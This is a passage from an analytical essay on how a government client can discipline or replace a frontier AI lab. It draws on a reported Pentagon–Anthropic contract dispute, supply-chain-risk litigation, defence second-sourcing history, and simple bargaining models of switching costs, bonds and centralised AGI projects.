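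Both accounts could be partly true. Sankar says that people who build applications on the platform choose which models to use, so Palantir may have moved the standard functions to other models in the spring while some analysts kept running their own tools on Claude. The BBC also gives no separate end date for Maven, so its sources may have been thinking mainly of use elsewhere. Both accounts need some caution, because Michael wanted the migration to look quick and easy, and some of the former officials and contractors who spoke to the BBC may have had old information.

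I put more weight on the dates, because nobody disputes that the Pentagon missed its own deadline. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the time it took showed that such tools are not "plug and play". She thought Claude's deep integration into Maven would have made it hard to remove quickly.

Even after October, Michael did not deny all Pentagon use of Claude. When CNBC asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon used it at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities", and also ruled out supply-chain activities and the uses that Anthropic refuses. That could leave office work or cyber defence. According to Freedom Bunker, which reposts the exchange, he had in May called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because of its ability to find and patch software flaws. The government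 could apparently want one of Anthropic's models for a particular skill while the Pentagon was removing the others.

### How well the replacements work

Michael said the change had "been great". He said Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them much better than Anthropic's models, and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Sankar said the replacement had not affected operations. Neither man offered any measurements, and both had reasons to sound satisfied.

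Users may well have preferred the newer ChatGPT. Frontier models have recently improved so quickly that one released six months after another will typically be clearly better, whichever lab made it. A fair test would compare the new models with the Claude that the Pentagon would have had by September if it had kept the contract. If a client compares the successor only with the incumbent's old model, some of the general progress in AI will look like a benefit of switching.

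People on the other side of the argument offered no better evidence. The BBC's sources regarded Claude as a fundamental tool for handling large amounts of information, and a former senior defence official recalled concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI. These comments show only that people expected a loss.

An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent at a defence conference that they can use it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the difference on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, which did not let users build agents or connect the models to their inboxes. The official would presumably have had much the same complaint if GenAI.mil had offered Claude.

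The replacements Sankar mentioned included open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, as well as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google. Nemotron is far behind the leading models, so some of the Pentagon's work probably doesn't need a frontier model. For those tasks, the main obstacles to switching would have been engineering and approvals.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

The threat to end the contract had little force because the contract was tiny compared with Anthropic's other business. The table compares the contract's $200 million ceiling with three measures of Anthropic's revenue. The first comes from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) and the second from Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). The third is four times the quarterly revenue reported in ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue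 in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

| Measure of Anthropic's revenue | Amount | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole of 2025 | $4.59 billion | 4.4% |
| Yearly rate in February 2026 | $14 billion | 1.4% |
| Yearly rate in the third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 0.3% |

At the February rate, Anthropic earned $200 million in about five days. By the summer it earned that much in little more than a day. The comparison overstates what the company lost, because $200 million was the most the Pentagon could spend, and the payments could have been spread over more than one year. Anthropic states in its prospectus that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue, as Mint reports. For 2025 that would be less than $46 million, though the figure may not include sales through Palantir or Amazon.

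The supply-chain label threatened more of Anthropic's business than the loss of the contract did. Within days, ten defence companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Anthropic says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in missed business and damaged its reputation. This is the company's own estimate, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) points out. Anthropic also has a reason to describe the harm as large, because it is suing over it.

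Anthropic could have lost billions and still grown very quickly. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion. If the label reduced that revenue by $3 billion, the loss was 15 times the contract's ceiling but only about 8 per cent of what the company would otherwise have earned. Adevărul reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, so investors evidently did not think the Pentagon's hostility would ruin it.

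Anthropic did not give up its two exceptions before the deadline or after the government carried out its threat. It could afford to lose such a small contract, but that may not be why it refused. Amodei told CBS that crossing the red lines would be "contrary to American values", and some companies might hold such a position even if they stood to lose much more. Anthropic might also have lost customers or researchers by giving in.

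| | SpaceX, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government bought | Launches, flights for astronauts and satellite services | Access to finished AI models |
| Substitutes | Too few for most of the contracts | Several labs, but the Pentagon relied on Claude alone |
| What the company could lose | Business that it calls critical | Less than 1% of revenue, plus customers put off by the label |
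| What the government did | Kept most of the contracts | Stopped Pentagon use by October, after missing its own deadline |
| What the company did | Withdrew its own threat within hours | Kept its two exceptions |

Carrying out the threat to drop SpaceX would have hurt the company, but it would have harmed the government too much for it to go ahead. The government could drop Anthropic with some harm to itself, and Anthropic could withstand the loss.

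Neither outcome fits the idea that competition disciplines the contractor. The prospect of losing the work to a rival did not change Anthropic's terms, although the Pentagon now has several suppliers and can expect better behaviour from them and from any future sole supplier that remembers what happened.

### Powers that go beyond the contract

Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observes that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked exclusion law when it could have wound down its purchases through ordinary procurement channels. At a court hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). When a client stops buying, the contractor loses that client's spending. Exclusion also makes other companies stop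 using the contractor's product in their work for the client.

Hegseth relied on two laws, which Mondaq (2026) explains. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act and is broader, covering the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product, add unwanted functions to it, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. Only the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit hears challenges under the second law, so Anthropic had to fight two cases over the same facts.

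Early rulings left only part of the ban in force. A California court temporarily stopped the administration from enforcing the wider measures, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the order under section 4713. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic was then excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

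The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued its final ruling on 27 August. According to its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. It had also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if that business had nothing to do with the military. The order describes the record offered to justify these measures as "slim". Judge Lin rejected the use of section 3252, held that the designation violated the First Amendment, and permanently barred the government from enforcing the wider ban. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called it "unlawful retaliation".

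On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other order by two votes to one. According to Mondaq, the majority held that section 4713 does not require a hostile supplier. It was enough, in the majority's view, that the way Anthropic trains Claude could restrict what the military can do with it, even if the company could not access the model once the Pentagon had installed it. The majority also accepted that no milder measure would have dealt with the problem, and held that the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedures beforehand was harmless.

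The two courts disagree about why the government acted. Judge Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit majority found no connection between the order and the company's public statements about AI safety, and attributed the order to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term. The majority's reading may be more worrying for future contractors, because it implies that a lab can lose access to a whole market by declining a clause in one negotiation.

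The surviving ban is much narrower than the one Hegseth announced. Mondaq advises contractors that they have no duty to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. Even then, the ban covers only work on that contract, so a company that builds aircraft for the Pentagon could still let its accountants use Claude.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign suppliers to cover any government contractor. Anthropic also argued that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026).

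The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases. Three cases are a small sample, and even if Anthropic won at the rehearing, the decision would come after the Pentagon had moved its work elsewhere.

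Governments also have powers over a lab outside procurement. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mint reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to make sure it complied, and restored them after the department lifted the restrictions. Whatever the department's reasons, a government that can interrupt sales of a lab's best products can do the lab far more damage than the loss of a $200 million contract would.

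An international body would probably have none of these powers. It could dismiss a lab and refuse to hire it again, but it could not tell a member state's defence contractors which software to use, or restrict the lab's exports. It would have to persuade the lab's home government to act, and that government might side with the lab. A treaty could give the body comparable powers, for example through Forethought's proposed limits on outside training.

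Powers of this kind can also hurt the client, because a careful lab may charge more or avoid government work if refusing a clause can get it excluded. That hasn't happened to the Pentagon so far, since three large labs signed contracts with it during the dispute. But a lab risks much less by selling a finished model than by building a specialised site or assigning most of its researchers to a project.

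### From finished models to a training programme

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic's model with similar models that other labs had already built for commercial customers. It also kept Palantir, so analysts still had Maven and its data while the language model changed. A client that hires a lab to train a new model can expect neither advantage. If the project is ahead of the commercial market, no rival has an equivalent to sell, and no separate company keeps the rest of the system running while the client switches labs.

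The overlap would also be harder to arrange. Anthropic had finished its models before the dispute, so the military could keep using them for months with little new work from the company. But a training programme needs its researchers' full attention. A lab that knew it was being replaced could move its best people to other projects, and the client might get half a year of poor work while it waited for the successor. If training stopped altogether for eight months, the project would fall about 9 points behind on Epoch AI's index at the recent rate of progress.

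The threat of dismissal would have more force in a project as large as the one Forethought proposes, though, because losing the income could seriously hurt any lab. By late 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, almost all of it for computing, according to Mint. That is roughly 13 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. A lab that had taken on commitments of that size for one public client would lose far more than a few days' sales if it were dismissed. But the client would have as much trouble as NASA did finding anyone else to do the work.

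## What would make replacement possible, and what it costs

When President Trump threatened SpaceX's contracts in 2025, NASA had been paying for a second crew capsule, Boeing's Starliner, for more than ten years. Starliner took two astronauts to the space station in 2024 but flew home empty because of thruster problems, and the astronauts returned on SpaceX's Dragon. A replacement strengthens the client's threat to switch contractors only if it works when the client needs it, and the client has to start paying for it long before it knows whether there will be a dispute.

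### Keeping a second lab ready

A second source is another contractor that the client keeps able to do the same work. In the base example, leaving lab A costs the client 35 on top of lab B's price of 62: 15 for set-up and 20 for delay. The client could lower both by getting B's staff their security clearances, approving B's model for its networks, and giving B enough work to learn the records and tools. If that cuts set-up to 3 and delay to 4, the most A can charge falls from 97 to

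62 + 3 + 4 = 69,

and the equal-split price falls from 76 to 62, the price at the award. On price alone, readiness is therefore worth up to 14 a year.

A ready second lab is worth less to a client that has other protection. In the example, a client that owns the weights and the sites already pays only 65, so having a second lab ready saves it just 3 more. The benefit also depends on A's opening bid. If A would have bid low for the first contract in the hope of charging 76 later, it will bid higher once it knows that the client is keeping B ready. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* models two rounds of purchasing in which suppliers learn from the work and newcomers have to pay to enter. In this model, splitting the work sometimes lowers the buyer's total cost, and the case for splitting is often stronger when suppliers can't pass their later gains back to the buyer through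 low opening bids.

Readiness also limits the demands A can make on matters other than price. At a price of 62, A can extract concessions worth up to 7 instead of 35. If there is a one in ten chance each year that the client has to leave A for another reason, such as a failed security review, switching for 7 instead of 35 saves another 2.8 a year on average.

B will want payment for all this. If preparation costs 25 at the start and B's retainer is 6 a year, the client's yearly saving of 14 on price falls to 8, and it needs a little over three years to recover the 25. For the economy as a whole, the 14 is only a transfer from A to the client, while the hours B's engineers spend preparing are a real cost.

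### Why a second source can weaken the first

A developer usually knows its own costs better than the government does. *Second sourcing and the experience curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models a weapon whose developer makes the first batch under a contract and then must bid against a second company for the rest. The government can also buy a different system, at a still higher cost.

The dearer system is useful because it discourages the developer from exaggerating. Suppose A's cost is 55 three times in four and 90 the rest of the time, and only A knows which. If the client pays whatever A claims to need, A always claims 90. If the client instead pays 55 when A reports 55, and buys the alternative for 97 when A reports 90, A gains nothing by lying. The client's average cost is then

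¾ × 55 + ¼ × 97 = 65.5

instead of 90. The weak point is that a client that has just heard "90" would rather pay 90 than 97. Anton and Yao characterise production contracts that make the cut-off credible in such cases. For an AI project, the dearer alternative might be an open model plus a great deal of extra work.

Riordan and Sappington (1989), in *Second Sourcing*, are less hopeful. In their model of a multi-stage defence purchase, a second source is often of limited value, and in many cases it makes the expected result worse than with a single supplier. A developer puts effort into research partly because it expects profitable production orders later, so losing some of that profit to a second source weakens its incentive to do the research.

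The bargaining formula from the ownership case shows how little it takes to put A off. An improvement that costs A 14 and adds 20 to the project earned A a reward of 16 when A owned the model, because A could also sell the improvement elsewhere for 12. If the client can pass it on to B, A's reward becomes

½ × (20 + 12 − *c*),

where *c* is the part of the 20 that the client could still get from B. Once *c* exceeds 4, a fifth of the improvement's value, A no longer makes it.

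Much therefore depends on whether B receives A's work or does its own. *Back to the Future* (Letts, McGinn and Beutel, 2023) describes leader-follower arrangements, in which one company develops a product and teaches another to make it. The US Air Force used one for ejection seats because it wanted identical seats in three types of aircraft, and the savings reportedly more than covered the cost of qualifying the second company. But the paper recommends moving away from the method. Companies were reluctant to develop something they would have to hand to a competitor, and some found they did better by not leading.

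Some companies also found that when the winner got 60 per cent of an order or less, they could earn more by bidding high and supplying the remainder. For example, if each unit costs 0.55, a winner that sells 60 units at 0.62 earns 4.2, while a loser that sells the other 40 at 0.80 earns 10. A client can prevent this by capping the price of the loser's share.

A supplier may itself want a second source. Farrell and Gallini (1986), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, treat it as a way for a monopolist to reassure customers who fear being locked in. Suppose a one-year job is worth 100 to the client, which would have to spend 30 adapting its systems to A's model. If the client expects A to raise its price to 76 after the systems are adapted, it doesn't hire A, because the remaining 24 wouldn't cover the 30 it spent. If A first licenses its technology to B, and the client can then expect to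 pay 62, the remaining 38 covers the adaptation and the client signs. A earns 7 instead of nothing.

### Fighter engines and missiles

In the late 1970s the F100 engine in the Air Force's F-15 fighters had serious faults, and the Air Force and the manufacturer, Pratt and Whitney, couldn't agree on who should pay to fix them. The Air Force was about to put the same engine into the F-16, which would make it even more dependent on Pratt and Whitney. General Electric had developed an alternative with its own money, so the Air Force brought in General Electric as a second supplier. From 1984 the two companies competed every year for shares of the order, and General Electric got 75 per cent of the first one.

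Letts and colleagues report that the arrangement saved $2–3 billion over twenty years and doubled the engines' reliability. Pratt and Whitney's own engine got much better. Mechanics removed the old F100 for repair 7.3 times per thousand flight hours, and its successor about 4 times. The cost per flight hour fell from $585 to between $285 and $345.

Some of that improvement would probably have come anyway, since the successor was a later design and the Air Force helped to pay for it. But Pratt and Whitney had already had several years as sole supplier to deal with the faults. The Air Force had to keep separate supplies of parts for two engines, and its accounts were too inconsistent to establish how much it saved overall. Critics say it should have given General Electric the whole order, but the Air Force did not yet know how General Electric's engine would turn out.

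The Pentagon gained a second source for the Tomahawk cruise missile by having two contractors teach each other their halves of the work. General Dynamics made the airframe and McDonnell Douglas the guidance system. Each company gained a trade secret in return for the one it gave up, so neither had much reason to teach badly. From the mid-1980s, both could build whole missiles and compete for yearly orders. Letts and colleagues report that reliability rose from 80 to 97 per cent and that the programme expected to save $630 million by 1994. Bringing in the second source cost less than 2 per cent of projected production costs.

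These successes may not be typical, because they are well known and the Pentagon chose where to try the method. Lyon (2006), in *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, used data on tactical missiles to correct for that choice. The Pentagon was more likely to bring in a second source after an incumbent had quality-control problems, and where the two suppliers would have found it hard to collude. With the correction, Lyon found that a second source significantly reduced the government's costs.

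*Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* (Lyon 2000), an earlier study of 14 missile systems with an average of 12.5 years of production each, is less encouraging. For missiles with complex guidance, adding a second source made the suppliers learn faster but lose some economies of scale, and unit costs were lower by the seventh year. For simple missiles there was no apparent saving. Lyon left open whether the savings justified the cost of transferring the technology and the possible harm to research.

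Two Virginia Tech studies show how a client can get lower prices and still lose money. *The effects of competition on defense contractor pricing behavior* (1988) found that the first source of five Sidewinder missile subsystems cut its prices faster after a second source arrived. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990) found losses in all four missile programmes it examined. Both findings could be right because a second production line costs money and leaves each supplier with smaller batches.

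Seven years is a very long time in AI. The missile studies also concern the production phase, when companies make thousands of copies and get better at it, whereas a lab can copy its weights for next to nothing. Almost all the cost of an AI project is in development, where Riordan and Sappington's worry about effort is most serious.

Splitting a training run is also more wasteful than splitting an order for missiles, because two half-sized runs don't add up to one full-sized model. Cunningham and colleagues reported that, for small models, better methods make the same computing power about 2.5 times as effective each year. At that rate, giving a quarter of A's machines to B would set A back by four months of progress in methods, and an even split would set it back by nine. B, with a quarter of the machines, would be a year and a half behind where it would be with all of them. A client could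 avoid this by letting A do the large training runs while B adapts, tests and operates the finished models. B would then learn the client's systems, but not how to train models at the project's scale.

The client can require the lab to keep two suppliers for some inputs. The Air Force had General Electric do this with ammunition for the A-10 attack aircraft. The estimated development cost rose from $9.2 million to $15 million, but Letts and colleagues report that each round cost 80 per cent less than originally estimated. A lab could similarly qualify two data-centre companies, which would make at least the machines easier to replace.

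Second sources are also easy to cancel because their costs come before any savings, and budgets don't show the price increases that competition prevents. In 2007 the White House budget office opposed an alternative engine for the F-35 fighter, arguing that competition wouldn't save enough to cover the high upfront costs, and Congress removed the funding by fiscal 2011. When the idea returned in 2023, opponents compared about $6 billion for developing a new engine with $2.5 billion for upgrading the existing one.

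### Rules for renewal

At renewal, the client can favour either the incumbent or its challengers in the competition. *Repeated Auctions of Incentive Contracts, Investment, and Bidding Parity* (1988), by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, argues that which side a regulator should favour depends on whether the incumbent's investments pass to its successor.

Suppose A could spend 12 on tidying its training code, which would save 20 for whichever lab holds the next contract. The client can't observe the effort, and it has fixed the next contract's price, so the winner will keep the saving. If the code passes to the winner and A has an even chance of winning, A expects to gain only 10, so it leaves the code as it is, although tidying it would make the project as a whole 8 better off. If the client favours A enough to give it a 70% chance of winning, A expects to gain 14 and does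 the work, but the client will sometimes keep A when B would have been better.

If the saving would stay with A because it comes from what A's engineers have learned, A needs no such encouragement. Nobody benefits from the saving if A loses, so A's incentives already match the project's interests. The client can then concentrate on price. An incumbent known to be cheaper can win by bidding just under B, so the client does better to give B an advantage in the bidding. If the client counts B's bid of 62 as 57, A has to come down to 57. The danger is that A bids too high and loses, and the client pays 62, plus the cost of switching, for work that A could have done for 55.

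Frontier labs make both transferable and non-transferable investments. Documented code and weights pass to a successor, which is a reason to favour the incumbent, but researchers' judgment does not, which is a reason to favour the challenger. However, a client that favours the challenger also gives the incumbent a reason not to document its work.

Paying A for what it leaves behind might work better than tilting the competition, if the parties could agree on a price. *Franchise Bidding without Holdups* (Harstad and Crew, 1999) proposed letting the bids for the franchise also set the price of the assets that change hands, which would avoid the disputes over depreciation that Williamson expected. In a simple version, the client fixes the fee for the next contract, and challengers bid for the contract and A's secure site together. The highest bid decides who succeeds A and what A receives. But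 with only one challenger, the bid may be barely above what the site would sell for as an ordinary data centre.

Bidders could price the weights this way because they can test a model through queries before they own a copy. They would need to know whether A was keeping a copy, since a model is worth less if a competitor also has it. They would also need to bid shortly before the handover, because a valuation that is several months old could be badly out of date.

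Know-how is harder to sell because, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, buyers can't judge information until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. A client could instead pay for a result, by holding back part of A's fee until B's engineers, working only from A's documents and code, had trained a small model that behaved like A's. This test would expose gaps in the documents while A's staff were still under contract to fill them.

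Difficulties in transferring technology and manufacturing know-how have held back earlier second-source programmes, according to Letts and colleagues. They advise clients to secure the data rights they need as early as possible. Before the award, A has to compete with other bidders on the price of those rights. If giving them up would cost A 14 a year in later profit, it will want about that much in return, but a lab that never counted on that profit might ask for less.

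### Sanctions short of dismissal

A lab knows that the client won't dismiss it for delivering a safety report a month late. The client may do better with a penalty that it can impose without seriously harming itself.

Suppose A charges 76, and a fifth of the work is summarising documents. A receives 15.2 for that part and spends 11 doing it. B would charge 12.4, and moving the work would cost the client only 2, because any good model can summarise. The client would save 0.8, so it can credibly threaten to move the summarising, even though replacing A entirely would cost 97 against A's price of 76. But A would lose only 4.2, so it won't concede anything worth more to it than that, unless it fears that B will use the summaries to learn the client's systems and then compete for the rest of the work.

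The threat works because the client chose the part of the work with the lowest switching cost. A threat to move a fifth of an unfinished training run would be hardly more believable than a threat to move all of it. The Pentagon now has several suppliers of models on its networks, so it can make this sort of threat at little cost.

Withholding fees is cheaper still, because the client keeps the money. To deter misconduct, the client must withhold more than the lab's gain divided by the chance of catching it. If A saves 6 by cutting a test short and inspectors catch this half the time, the client has to hold back more than 12. A earns only 7 a year at a price of 62, so it would want a higher fee before accepting this term. It would also worry that the client might invent a fault to keep the money. Having an independent panel decide whether A had done the test properly would help with both problems,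 provided the panel could see enough of a classified project to judge.

### Bonds and hostages

Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) addresses the same problem by comparing contractual safeguards to the hostages that rulers once exchanged. A buyer that stands to lose something if it cancels can persuade a supplier to make specialised investments and charge less. Williamson used this idea to explain why rival oil companies in Canada supplied one another with fuel, since each would suffer if the exchange broke down. A good hostage is painful for the giver to lose but of little use to the holder, because a holder who wants it will look for an excuse to keep it.

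The table applies this to the base example, with no second lab ready and an equal split of the gain.

| What the parties agree | A's lowest price | Highest price A can charge | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bond | 55 | 97 | 76 |
| A loses 20 to a third party if dismissed | 35 | 97 | 66 |
| A loses 20 to the client if dismissed | 35 | 77 | 56 |
| Client pays A 12 if it dismisses A | 67 | 109 | 88 |

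A bond that goes to a third party makes the threat of dismissal stronger but no more credible, because dismissal costs the client as much as before. A bond paid to the client makes the threat both stronger and more credible. But a bond of 40 would reduce the client's cost of leaving A to 57, which is less than the 62 it was paying for good work, so the client would dismiss A just to collect the bond.

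The last row shows the compensation a lab might demand before building a specialised site that costs 12. The payment protects the lab and weakens the client's threat, but the contract could reduce the amount as the lab recovers its investment.

The client could also make its threat more credible by posting a bond of 15, which it would forfeit to a third party if it paid A more than 62. The most it would be willing to pay A would then fall from 97 to 82. A legislature could have much the same effect by refusing to fund a higher price. Either device could fail badly if A had a good reason to ask for more, such as a sudden rise in the price of chips.

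A could also offer a hostage other than money by depositing its training code and documents with an escrow agent, who would release them to B if the client dismissed A for a specified reason. Releasing them would hurt A and also lower the switching cost. By Williamson's test, though, they are dangerous to deposit because the client would very much like to have them. The escrow agent would need to be beyond the client's control, which is difficult when the client is a government and the code is classified.

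### One project or several

Most of these remedies need another capable lab, and some plans for a public project would leave none. Merging the leading labs into the project would absorb lab B, while barring frontier development outside the project would leave B in business but unable to keep up.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers other reasons such a merger might be wise. A single project would have no western competitor to race, so it would have less reason to neglect safety. Pooling computing power might also lengthen the American lead over China enough to allow a pause at a dangerous moment. Thieves would have fewer security systems to target, and government resources would help protect those systems.

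Each of these advantages is uncertain. Teams inside one project can race one another, and regulation might reduce racing between separate projects. Competition can also improve safety, for example when labs scrutinise one another's systems. China might respond to centralisation by centralising its own work and trying harder to steal model weights. Forethought concludes, with little confidence, that centralising is probably bad on balance because it would concentrate power. A single project's rules could include checks and balances, but the people who wrote the rules could later abandon them, whereas a lab with competitors has to offer good terms to survive.

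A merger would also leave fewer outsiders who could recognise malpractice and had a reason to expose it. This would be a serious loss for a client, because engineers at a rival lab are best placed to tell it whether A has a good reason for delaying a safety report.

If a merger removes B, the client can only accept A's price or go without the work. A can then charge up to 100, and the equal-split price with an immediate stoppage is 77.5. That is 15.5 a year more than the price of 62 that a ready B makes possible, but only 1.5 more than the 76 the client would have paid with an unprepared B. A client that has never kept a second lab ready may therefore think a merger costs it almost nothing.

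A ban on outside development, which Forethought later proposed for an international project, has the same effect more gradually. If B starts 7 points behind A and then has to stop training, it will be 21 points behind a year later. Replacing A will then cost 137 for work worth 100.

The American rocket industry had a milder version of this problem. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their launch businesses in United Launch Alliance. *Competition, Procurement and Learning-By-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* examines this "merger-to-monopoly" with a model in which experience makes rockets cheaper and more reliable. One company that handles every launch learns faster than two that split them, which is a real argument for merging. But the government regained an alternative when SpaceX developed the Falcon 9, which was possible because no treaty barred SpaceX from building rockets.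 A ban on frontier training outside the project would prevent an AI lab outside it from doing the same.

Adding labs also adds places where someone could steal the weights. If each site has an independent 5 per cent chance of a theft each year, two sites have a 9.75 per cent chance of at least one. That increase of 4.75 percentage points cancels the 14 a year that readiness saves if a theft would cost the client about 295, roughly three times the value of a year's work. A theft could easily cost more than that if the model is well ahead of the commercial frontier.

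Having several labs compares less badly with having a single project if the single project would attract more determined thieves, as Forethought expects. If merging two labs raised the chance of theft at the remaining site from 5 to 10 per cent, the merged site would be no safer than the two separate ones. Part of the risk also comes from the number of people and buildings involved, regardless of whether they belong to one project or several. A government could also provide or require strong security at every lab.

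B doesn't necessarily need its own copy of the weights to be ready to take over. If the client owns the site, B's engineers can practise there on the client's machines. This creates no new copies, so the added risk comes mainly from letting more people in. The project could also hire two labs to take turns, one training the current model while the other plans the next. Each would have a recent record of working at the project's scale, and neither would have to give up half the machines during a large run. They would still have to learn each other's methods at every handover, as new contractors did with each generation of GPS satellites.

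A narrower monopoly would give one project the sole right to carry out the first and most expensive stage of training, and let private companies adapt and sell the resulting models. The client could replace any of those companies fairly easily, but would still depend on whoever ran the first stage, the hardest part to replace. If every other lab stopped doing that work and the client later wanted a second source, it would probably have to wait two or three years.
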